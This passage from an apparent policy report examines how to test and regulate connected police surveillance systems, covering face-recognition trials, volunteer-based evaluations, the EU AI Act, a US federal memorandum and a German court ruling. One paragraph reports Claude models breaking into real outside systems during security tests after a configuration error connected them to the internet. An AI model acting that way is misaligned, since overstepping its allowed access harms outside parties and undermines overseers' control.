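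Differences in the cameras, lighting and watchlist photographs may all have contributed to this gap, and the software may have changed between the tests. Too many conditions differed to tell which mattered. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide for a police force assessing what its own vans can do, though a force with different cameras would need its own test.

The two tests also led to a disagreement about bias. Both found that the system was best at recognizing Black men, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) concludes that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, while one in four participants was Black. If mistakes were equally likely for everyone, four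 or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to estimate the size of a disparity, but the result is a reason to keep looking for one.

*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports the force's own records of 76 deployments, with about 2.6 million faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones. Based on NPL's results, about 50 false alerts would be expected with an average watchlist of 2,000. The true rate may be lower in Essex because a smaller share of the population is Black or Asian than in NPL's test. The cameras may also have counted some people several times, and operators may have dismissed some bad matches without recording a false alert.

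These records can't show how many wanted people the system missed. After the system's first false alert, in October 2024, the force replayed that day's footage at a threshold of 40 and found four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. The live system had made four correct alerts that day, so it had apparently found at most half of the people it could have. This is close to the Cambridge result, though eight people is a very small sample.

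The false alerts also exposed faults that NPL's test could not have found. The first false alert came from a low-resolution thumbnail on the watchlist. The supplier changed the software to reject such pictures, but in August 2025 it accepted another one, which led to another false alert. Eight days later, a side-view photograph of a missing child matched the wrong person with a score of 75. In NPL's test, which used front-facing custody photographs, no false alert had scored above 61.

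Essex paused its deployments that day. It has since raised the minimum size for faces, consulted its ethics committee and resumed, still at threshold 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's count of 353,000 further faces scanned without a false match. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the system failed to match someone it should have.

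A trial without known participants can fail to measure detection at all. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The system may have missed every wanted person who passed the cameras, or there may have been none to detect. Including twenty volunteers on the watchlist would have helped to show which had happened.

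### From a component to a working shift

The US Defense Department's guidance on testing AI describes separate tests for the model, its integration with other components, how people work with it, and the finished system in operation. In the red pickup example, a model test would measure how often the software reads a plate correctly. An integration test would check that the plate, time and camera reach the registration search unchanged. A test with analysts would check whether they notice that the truck in the picture is orange. An operational test would check whether they still notice at 2 a.m. with three other calls waiting.

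Starting with small tests saves effort because a fault in the plate search is much easier to find before forty people are involved. The last test is still necessary even if the system passes all the earlier ones.

NIST's ARIA program, which began in 2024, tests AI applications in a similar sequence of model testing, red-teaming and field testing with ordinary users. Its pilot tasks were discussing television shows without giving away the plot, planning meals, and answering questions about places. The pilot was mainly a trial of the method, and none of its tasks involved finding a person. Field testing would still be useful for surveillance systems, because an ordinary user may cause a failure that no red-teamer thought to look for.

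Large field tests can also use old equipment. *Integrating AI into CCTV Systems* (Yao, 2024) reports a test that connected AI software to sixteen existing cameras at a community college and measured the time from an event in front of a camera to a notification on someone's phone. The AI software alone took about 6.5 seconds to process the video, a figure a vendor could truthfully advertise, but a security guard would wait an average of 26.8 seconds for a notification about unusual behavior.

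### A test with volunteers

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a police system that joins plate reads, files and identity databases. NPL's method could be extended to such a system.

1. List every data source, with how far back it goes, who may search it and under what rules. Record the model version and settings too. Include sources that staff reach by exporting a file, as British analysts do with plate reads.
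2. Define each task by what the staff start with, what they must find and how long they have. For example: "Starting from one sighting of this car, find the driver's home within an hour."
3. Recruit volunteers who agree to staff searching for them in real records, and who give the testers the correct answers in a sealed file. Include people who borrow cars, have moved recently or share a name with a relative.
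4. Assign the volunteers at random to staff working with the full system, without the model, or without one of the data sources. Analysts should not search twice for the same person, because they would remember the answer.
5. Mix in cases where the right answer is "nobody", such as a car from another state whose owner is in none of the databases.
6. Record each answer, the time and cost, and every wrong person the staff named. Also record whether they would have acted on the answer.

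Comparing the full system with its two reduced versions shows what each part contributes. Calculating the interaction measure requires one more rate, from a group of staff who have neither the model nor the data.

Suppose that staff with the full system find the homes of 48 of 60 volunteers. The success rate is 80%, but another 60 volunteers would probably give a somewhat different result. A common way to show this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of volunteers and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

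[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The system found 48 of the 60 volunteers, which gives an interval of about 68% to 88%. The test is therefore good evidence that the system finds most people like the volunteers, but not that it finds at least three quarters of them. To support the stronger claim at the same observed rate, the testers would need about 300 volunteers.

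If another 60 volunteers are assigned to staff who have the same data but no model, and those staff find 30, the model has raised the share found by 30 percentage points. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 14 to 46 points. The model almost certainly helps, but 60 people per group is too few to show whether it helps a little or a lot.

Suppose the staff also receive 60 cases with no right answer and name somebody in six of them. That is a false accusation rate of 10%, with a confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. Those six people are real, so the testers have to make sure that nobody visits them and that the wrong answers don't stay in police files.

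The intervals account for chance but not for unrepresentative volunteers. A volunteer may have a stable address and an ordinary car, while someone in hiding may have neither. Walking the same 60 people past a camera ten times gives 600 passes but not 600 independent results, because if the software confuses a person with a stranger once, it will often do so again. In NPL's Corsight test, three of 401 people accounted for all the false alerts at threshold 55.

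Testers also have to check their own record of which matches are correct. NPL found that four people in its custody photographs were also volunteers. If it had left those photographs in, it would have counted correct matches as errors. A test that uses real police files could have the same problem if a volunteer has an old record under another name.

### Copies, live records and bystanders

Testing with invented records is safest for the public. Testing with a copy of the real records, on computers with no connection to the working system, is more realistic because the copy includes their errors. Police could use such a copy for most of the test and use the live system only for questions that require it, such as how analysts behave during a busy shift.

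Singapore AISI advises testers to reproduce the tools, filters and stored history that users would have, while isolating the test from live services. These aims conflict because every outside service that makes a test more realistic also lets the test affect the world. For example, a test entry on a shared police hot list could lead officers in the next town to stop a volunteer at gunpoint.

A test that is meant to be isolated can still reach real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Because instructions to the model aren't enough, a tester of a police system should block outgoing alerts and connections in the network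 itself and check that the block works before starting.

A volunteer can't consent for everyone else in the records. A search for one person's home may return a spouse's name, and a search for "associates" may return a neighbor who leaves for work at the same time. Testers could recruit whole households or groups of friends and hide everyone else's details from the results. NPL discarded matches between passers-by and the custody photographs because it couldn't check them. But its filler pictures came from the custody records of about 116,000 people who hadn't volunteered.

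Some researchers object to testing face recognition on the public without stronger rules. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* describes research concluding that live police trials in Britain and Europe lack rigorous oversight. The objection is strongest when police make real arrests during a "trial" but measure little. Adding volunteers makes such a trial more informative, but the cameras still scan everyone else on the street, so the testers need a reason why they couldn't answer their question with recorded footage.

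### Who can refuse a test

Outside testers need an ordinary user's account, a list of the data sources, and the ability to turn them off. They also need to know the model version and settings, see the search logs, and talk to the staff. Access to the model alone, or a demonstration by the vendor, would provide very little of this. With some systems, testers will also have to work on the operator's premises and keep personal data there.

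The police force can refuse a test, and so can the vendor if its contract allows. Other agencies can also refuse, because much of the data may be theirs. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Police have abused Flock cameras* (2026), agencies that use Flock's cameras will be able to choose which kinds of investigation others may search their data for. A town that allows outside searches only for kidnapping and homicide would presumably block a test search unless it agreed to an exception.

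*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives examples of what happens when auditors have no right of access. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across government databases. It was refused access and could publish only its method and its human rights findings. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of a face recognition system that the law restricted to fugitives. The examinations showed that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. An accuracy test wouldn't have found this, because all of those searches could have returned the right person.

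Testers who are allowed to audit a system may not be allowed to publish the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organization, Eticas, finished an audit of a Latin American child-welfare system in March 2020, but the report was never released. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They recommend that the institutions funding these systems require independent evaluation. Eticas sells such evaluations and would benefit from this requirement, but it would also give testers authority that doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill.

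A police force that invites outside testers may still dispute their findings. London's Metropolitan Police gave University of Essex academics access to six live face recognition trials, in which only eight of 42 matches proved correct. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force attacked the findings of the report it had commissioned. Agreeing in advance on the measures and the right to publish would leave less to argue about afterwards.

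Regulators also depend on being told the results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined software that British police were already using to search the Police National Database. At one threshold, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The government has since asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

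### Monitoring after the test

A system that passes its test may still have users who search for former partners, so somebody has to check the search logs too.

Reviewing a few searches at random will rarely catch improper ones. If ten of a department's 5,000 monthly searches are improper and a supervisor reads 50, the supervisor has about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Software can check all 5,000 for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate. Police in Bluffton, South Carolina, have added an AI tool that does this and alerts supervisors, according to *S.C. Police Use AI to Detect Misuse of Flock Camera Searches* (2026).

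Audits sometimes find misuse. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group, reports that the police department in Channahon, Illinois, placed an officer on leave after an audit revealed possible misuse of Flock's system.

The reasons officers enter for searches are often little help. The Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025) found vague and inconsistent reasons in one sheriff's logs. The ACLU of South Dakota's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that Flock once introduced a filter to block impermissible searches, but officers found that it accepted "hehehe" as a reason. Flock later switched to a menu, which stops officers from entering nonsense, but they can still select a false reason.

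A department should therefore test its audit software as well. With a supervisor's approval, staff could run 60 searches that imitate misuse, such as looking up one volunteer's car every night for a week, and count how many the software flags. They would also need to count the proper searches it flags, because a supervisor who receives 200 false warnings a month may stop reading them.

Outsiders can check this work only if they can see enough of the logs. The Current's *Glynn County PD uses Flock and audits but residents are still concerned* (2026) describes how police in Glynn County, Georgia, gave reporters partial audit data that suggested officers were following the department's rules. The data can support that conclusion only for the searches it includes.

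Monitoring should also cover missed matches, which logs don't record. Replaying footage at a lower threshold, as Essex did, is an easy way to look for them, but the force deletes its footage within 31 days, so it has to do this soon after the deployment. Including a few volunteers on the watchlist at each deployment would give a more reliable estimate of how many matches are missed. Essex now reviews its alerts and their outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter, which could reveal a disparity among the people it stops but not among those it misses.

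Operators should retest a connected system after some changes instead of waiting for the next review. A new data source can create a capability that nobody tested, and a new model can change both the success rate and the kinds of mistakes. A longer retention period, a longer watchlist, a lower threshold or access to another agency's cameras can also change what the system can do or how well it does it. The retest can be small if the change is small. Operators could run a fixed set of cases after every software update, and recruit new volunteers for larger changes such as adding an identity database.

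A fixed set of test cases makes it easy to compare versions of a system, just as NPL's 2022 video makes it easy to compare different companies' software. But the set becomes less informative over time, because it doesn't include new kinds of cameras or records and because a supplier that knew the cases could adjust its product to them.

### Do crime centers solve more crimes?

A system may find people reliably in tests without helping the police solve more crimes. Analysts might already have had the same leads, or officers might be too busy to follow them up. Two quasi-experimental studies examined whether real-time crime centers help the police solve more crimes. Such studies compare existing cases or districts without assigning them at random.

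Guerette and Przeszlowski (2023), in *Does the Rapid Deployment of Information to Police Improve Crime Solvability?*, matched violent crime cases in Miami that received the center's help with similar cases that did not. The odds that police cleared a case, usually by making an arrest, were 66% higher with the center's help. For example, if police cleared 30% of the unassisted cases, they would have cleared about 42% of the assisted ones.

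The main doubt is about how analysts chose the cases. They may have more often chosen cases where a camera had a clear view or a witness remembered part of a plate, and police would have solved more of those cases anyway. Matching can correct for this only if the case files record what made a case promising.

*Do Real-Time Crime Centers Improve Case Clearance?* (Arietti, 2024) studied Chicago, where police opened centers in different districts at different times. Clearance rates rose by about 5% for violent crime, 12% for property crime and 11% overall. Comparing districts avoids the problem of analysts picking promising cases, but a district that got a center also got staff, cameras and other equipment, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from connecting the data, let alone from any AI model.

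Together, the two studies are fair evidence that crime centers help police clear cases. They don't show that all the cleared cases were solved correctly, since arresting the wrong person can also count as a clearance. They also predate the newest assistants based on language models, so a department considering one can't assume the same benefit.

A department could test the assistant by giving it to analysts on randomly chosen shifts and comparing what happens to their cases with those from other shifts. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomized trial of a different police tool, which drafts reports from body-camera audio. The trial found no change in how long officers took to complete their reports.

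Mustafa and Husain's November 2026 paper also describes KnifeHunter, software that compares a photograph of a seized knife with a catalogue of known products. Police across the UK have used it, including in two rounds of a national campaign against knife crime, but according to the paper, nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. In tests with 125,000 extra pictures in the database, its mean average precision was 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones.

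KnifeHunter would be much easier to test than a system for finding people. A force could collect a few hundred seized knives, have an expert identify each one without seeing the software's answer, and compare the results with what officers entered in their reports.

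## Product rules: model, system and intended purpose

Product rules rely on a regulator's power to keep a product off the market, which a police force can't ignore, although it can turn outside testers away. The rules require a product's maker or seller to produce evidence about it before anyone uses it, as makers of medical devices already do. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, applies this approach to AI. Some of its duties apply to models and others to systems, so how well it protects people from a connected system depends on what counts as the system and who has to examine it.

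### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the Act's duties for police systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervising and assessing products.

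| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, including most live face recognition by police | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including police uses | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

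For a police force that wants to connect a language model to its own records, the Omnibus comes close to a broad pause in regulation, although National Law Review warns organizations not to treat it as one. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties were not delayed, but these largely exempt systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime. The bans and data protection law still apply.

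Some older systems have even longer to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a transition rule that gives public authorities until August 2, 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. The EU's own large databases for borders and policing have until the end of 2030. Statewatch's *Cop out*, a critique of the AI Act's security exemptions, reports that the agency managing these databases is building tools to profile travelers.

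The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are still the best guide to how regulators will probably read it. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### How the Act divides up a connected system

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act with the changes marked. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. An AI system is software that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. A language model becomes part of an AI system when someone gives it an interface and tools.

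The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer is whoever operates the system. An integrator is usually the provider of the finished system, even if another company trained the model. A force that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Most duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. With few exceptions, a system counts as high-risk only if its intended purpose appears on a list in the Act. Two identical installations can therefore have different legal duties if their providers describe different uses, even though their capabilities, meaning what staff could do with them, are the same.

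The European Commission tries to stop providers from exploiting this. If a provider presents a product as useful for almost anything, the draft guidelines treat high-risk uses as intended when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that forbids police profiling in its terms of service isn't protected if its sales demonstration shows an officer doing it.

The Commission's draft also treats several AI components as a single system when they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, even if each component is harmless on its own. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by selling one module that reads case files and another that ranks drivers. The draft excludes components that are separable and don't feed into the decision.

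This is close to treating capability as a property of the whole connected system, but it concerns combinations of AI components, and a table of plate reads isn't one. The Act deals with a new data source mainly through substantial modification, which is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

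### What model developers must assess

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Providers that release a model openly, with public weights, are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" linked to systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The provider must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use.

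Systemic risks can include harm to fundamental rights, so surveillance could count. But the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely. A model that let anyone identify strangers from a few online remarks might qualify. A single town's license plate searches probably wouldn't, however badly they affected residents, because the harm would be local and a much weaker model could run the searches.

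The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

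Signatories to the code agree to evaluate models with software and tools like those in their expected use, taking account of integrations they plan or know about. They also agree to put as much effort into eliciting a model's capabilities as a relevant misuser could. A developer that had identified surveillance as a systemic risk, and knew that police customers were connecting its model to plate databases, would therefore have good reason to test the model with a simulated database.

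Both conditions can easily go unmet, because surveillance is not one of the four required risks and a developer may never learn what a customer has connected to the model.

### What providers and police forces must assess

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will have to test it before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. The test data must take account of the place and setting where customers will use the system. This should discourage a vendor from testing only on sharp passport photographs if its customers use street cameras.

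The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include uses that result from interaction with other systems. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a test of what integration makes possible. However, the duty covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. For example, a provider might prevent an officer from searching for the same plate every night, but it can't correct another department's outdated hot list.

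The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Providers of police profiling systems do this themselves. A biometric system needs an outside assessment if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant standards, and a public authority does that assessment if the system is for police use. A face search tool may therefore need outside approval, while software that joins plate reads, arrests and family ties does not.

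A police force has a separate duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. It must describe:

- how it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

The force must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products, and update them when the facts change. The Omnibus lets the force refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material. The assessment may be useful, but it only describes and forecasts. It does not require the force to measure how often its analysts find the right person or name the wrong one.

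Providers may also test a high-risk system in real conditions before releasing it. Article 60 of the Act normally requires the participants' informed consent. Police tests can go ahead without consent when asking for it would defeat the test, provided the test doesn't harm the participants and the testers delete the participants' data afterwards. A test with volunteers, like the one outlined for plate reads and identity records, would meet the consent requirement for the volunteers, but the requirement would be harder to meet for the spouses and neighbors who also appear in the records.

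After release, the provider must monitor how the system performs, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The police force using the system must also monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months in most cases, and report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. But police don't have to hand over "sensitive operational data", which is data whose disclosure could jeopardize criminal proceedings. This exemption is sensible during a live investigation, but it means the provider may never see the searches that best show what its system can do.

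### Faces, profiles and license plates

The strictest rules are for face recognition and similar methods that identify people by their bodies. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes that the ban on live identification in public contains exceptions for police. They may use it, when strictly necessary, to:

- look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
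- prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

National law must allow each use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, so it would be difficult to justify scanning a shopping street against a general list of 2,000 wanted people. Waiting a few minutes before running the search doesn't avoid the ban, because the Act still counts a search after a short delay as live.

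Searches of older footage will have looser rules from December 2027. Police will need approval within 48 hours to look for a particular suspect, but not to identify a potential suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. They won't be allowed to run face searches unconnected to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

None of these rules covers a search for a red pickup. The European Commission's draft also excludes tracking someone by "a red scarf or a blue jacket", because clothing isn't biometric data. Under the biometric rules, an officer could follow a man past four cameras by his cowboy hat without approval, but might need approval to follow him by his face. This distinction makes sense if the concern is the sensitivity of facial data, but less so if it is the ability of police to follow someone across a city.

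Profiling is the category most relevant to linked records. It means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behavior, reliability or movements. Police systems intended for profiling during an investigation are high-risk. They can't use the exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents or checking that a form is complete. A separate ban, already in force, covers using AI to predict, based solely on a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. It doesn't prevent police from using AI to help assess a suspect when verifiable facts already connect that person to a crime.

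The Commission places plate readers that look for particular vehicles outside the high-risk category, because they are "vehicle-focused, not person-focused". It acknowledges that later use of the data could reveal a person's travel patterns, but doesn't say when such use would make the system high-risk.

In an example about money laundering, the draft excludes software that looks for suspicious transactions from the high-risk category, but includes it if someone adds names and account details and the system then assesses the people involved. By the same reasoning, software that flags unusual journeys would become high-risk once police linked the number plates to their owners' records. It might qualify even before that, because the Commission elsewhere counts singling out possible suspects from the general population as profiling. A tool like the one British police are trialling for drug routes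 would be a good test of this boundary if an EU force adopted it.

### One police system under the Act

Suppose a police force in an EU country lawfully has cameras, a plate database and case files. In December 2026 it adds a general-purpose model that can query all three, so an analyst can now search them for the red pickup with a one-sentence question.

If a software company sold the force the finished product, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. If the force's own engineers made the connections, the force is both. The roles are harder to assign when a force buys a general office assistant and connects its records through the settings menu.

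If the vendor presented that assistant as suitable for any kind of work, the vendor is probably the provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines. If the vendor clearly excluded police investigations, the force has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider itself. The vendor then doesn't have to cooperate or hand over its documentation, because it had specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the force would have to show that the system complies, although the developer of the underlying model may still have to give it some general information. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these changes of role.

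Whether the system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The classifications below follow from the Act and the Commission's draft examples.

| Purpose of the system | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Find a vehicle by its plate, shape or color | Not high-risk |
| Link crimes probably committed by the same person | Not high-risk |
| Suggest likely suspects from witness descriptions and records | High-risk, as profiling |
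| Compare faces in recorded footage with custody photographs | High-risk, as biometric identification |
| Predict who will commit a crime from a profile alone | Banned |

The first three purposes could all use the same cameras, plate reads, case files and model. An analyst could move from the first to the third by typing a different question. An inspector could not tell the purposes apart by examining the software, because a general-purpose model can run a new kind of search without any change to it.

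An unrestricted chat box connected to case files should therefore count as high-risk, because suggesting suspects is an obvious use of it. But the provider makes the first judgment, and if it decides that its product has no listed purpose, it doesn't have to register the product or file an explanation. Regulators can later overrule that decision, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

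If the force openly intends the system to suggest suspects, having an analyst check every name doesn't change its classification. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them differently. But the force can start using the system in December 2026 without a conformity assessment, a fundamental rights assessment or an entry in the register.

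#### Adding a fourth database

Suppose that the high-risk duties have taken effect and the system has passed its assessment. The force then connects a commercial database of names, phone numbers and relatives. In this example, analysts could previously name the right driver within an hour in 40% of cases, and with the database they can do so in 80%.

If the provider planned for commercial identity data in its original assessment, the new connection is not a substantial modification. If it didn't, the connection is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The purpose is still to suggest suspects. The vendor could argue that the connection hasn't weakened compliance either, since the system has become more accurate.

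A regulator could reply that the provider never assessed the risks to relatives with no connection to any crime, so the system no longer meets the Act's requirements on risk management. The regulator has the better argument, because those requirements cover fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Still, the Act sets no limit on how much a system's capability can grow before somebody must reassess it, and doubling the success rate doesn't by itself trigger a reassessment.

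If the change is substantial, the system needs a new conformity assessment. A force that made the connection itself would also become the provider. Even if the change isn't substantial, the force should update its fundamental rights assessment, because the system now affects a wider group of people.

#### Who would notice

The model's developer might notice unusual requests if the model runs on the developer's servers, but not if it runs on the force's own computers. The integrator would know if it maintained the connection, and the market surveillance authority would know if the force sent it an updated assessment.

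The EU's register of high-risk systems would be little help. Police systems go in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that police entries also omit several of the usual items, including the description of the data the system uses and the summary of the force's fundamental rights assessment. An official who looked up the system would not learn from its entry that the fourth database existed.

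Police have a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a public list of camera locations could help burglars avoid the cameras. That is a weaker reason to hide the fact that a force buys identity data, and it doesn't explain why a register closed to the public should leave out the data sources. Authorities can demand the full documentation, but they first need a reason to ask for it.

The Act wouldn't apply if an intelligence service used the same system exclusively for national security. If the police used it too, the European Commission's draft would treat the system as high-risk, but the intelligence service would still have none of a deployer's duties. The service could connect more databases without assessing the effect on anyone's rights.

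### Rules for US federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent federal product law, but the White House budget office (OMB) has set rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applied to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumed that certain law enforcement uses were high-impact, including identifying suspects and tracking private vehicles through public places. Its coverage of vehicles is broader than that of the Commission's draft.

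The memorandum required the agency using a system to test it before deployment, with tests that reflected the results the agency expected in the real world. If it couldn't inspect the vendor's model or code, it could send queries to the service and examine the answers. It also had to assess the system's impact, monitor it, train its staff and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop any high-impact use that didn't meet the requirements.

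An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer had to find, in writing, that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then had to report the waiver to OMB and track it. Limited pilot projects could also be exempt.

These terms leave the agency that wants to use the system considerable discretion. An agency could argue that a list of suspects is only a lead for a detective, and so isn't a principal basis for any decision. That argument would fail in Europe, where adding a human decision-maker doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category. The memorandum also didn't cover national security systems or bind state and local police, who run most of the American systems described earlier.

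### Does integration fall between provider and deployer?

Supporters of product rules can point out that a vendor's correction, such as the software change after Essex's first false alert, can reach every customer. A police force couldn't have made that change alone, and a court ruling about one wrongful stop might not have prompted it. Product rules also require evidence before people are harmed, and they give a small police force documentation that it might lack the bargaining power to demand.

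The objection is that neither the provider, which knows the software, nor the force, which knows its records, knows both. The provider can test the system on sample data and pass, and the force can then write an honest assessment of how it will use the system. Both will have done what the Act requires without anyone measuring what the analysts can do with the model and the real files together.

The worked case suggests that the objection is partly wrong. The Act makes somebody the provider at every step, although responsibility may be disputed. A force that substantially changes a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Commission's draft also prevents vendors from judging AI components one by one.

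The objection is right about testing, because European deployers must monitor a high-risk system and describe its likely effects but don't have to run a system evaluation on their own installation before using it. The American memorandum required the agency to do this but let the agency's own officer waive the requirement. A European rule could combine the agency's duty to test with the Act's outside supervision. It could also require police to list their data sources in the closed register and report each new one.

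This would cost money, and a force with thirty officers can't recruit hundreds of volunteers every time it connects a database. It could test the system on a small set of known cases and rely on a larger test by a similar force. The Omnibus instead moved toward later deadlines and less paperwork, partly because companies found the existing duties heavier than expected. But a list of connected databases would take an afternoon to write, and without one a regulator can't tell which systems to examine more closely.

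## Rules on combining and searching data

Lawmakers can also regulate the power of police to combine and search data, whatever product they use. Such a rule applies whether a vendor describes its software as an office assistant or a tool for finding suspects. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a detailed rule of this kind in 2023, and American courts have struggled with the same problem since 2010.

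### The German judgment

The German case concerned police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Both laws let the police link separate databases on one platform and search across them, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Hesse's police used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used their new power. hessenDATA runs on Palantir's Gotham software, according to *Information and resources on automated data analysis* by GFF, a civil rights group that helped bring the complaints.

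GFF reports that at the hearing, the two state governments described automated analysis as ordinary police work with "more power". The court agreed that the analysis served a legitimate purpose and could find signs of serious crime that police would otherwise miss. But it held that analyzing stored data is a separate intrusion on people's rights from collecting it, because joining records can produce information about a person that the police could not otherwise get. The intrusion affects everyone whose data the software processes, which can include people who are in police files only because they witnessed an accident.

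The intrusion is more serious when police analyze more data, when the data is more sensitive, and when they collected it by more intrusive means. It is also more serious when the method reveals more about people, makes more mistakes, is more likely to discriminate, or produces links that are harder to retrace. The more serious the intrusion, the stronger the grounds the law must require before police may run the analysis.

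| What the law lets police do | Grounds it must require |
|---|---|
| Learn no more about people's lives than police could realistically find by hand, only faster | Respect for the purpose for which police collected the data may be enough |
| Make a less severe intrusion | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a weaker sign of danger if the interests are especially weighty |
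| Make a serious intrusion | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something similarly weighty |

An "identifiable danger" means, roughly, that specific facts point to a particular foreseeable harm. Knowing from general experience that burglaries rise in winter would not be enough. Under the purpose rule in the top row, police who want to use old data for a new purpose generally need a specific lead, and the new purpose must be about as important as one that would have justified collecting the data.

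Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limits on the data or the methods. Their laws allowed self-learning software and open searches for statistical anomalies, and did not distinguish suspects from bystanders. The laws therefore fell in the bottom row of the table, but they allowed analysis as a precaution against listed crimes without requiring an identifiable danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision. It let Hesse keep using its provision until September 30, 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions that included a written justification for each analysis.

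The court judged the intrusions that the laws permitted, so it did not have to measure what hessenDATA could do. For the same reason, the states could not defend the laws by pointing out that software for unlimited analysis did not exist yet.

### Using the judgment to test an integration

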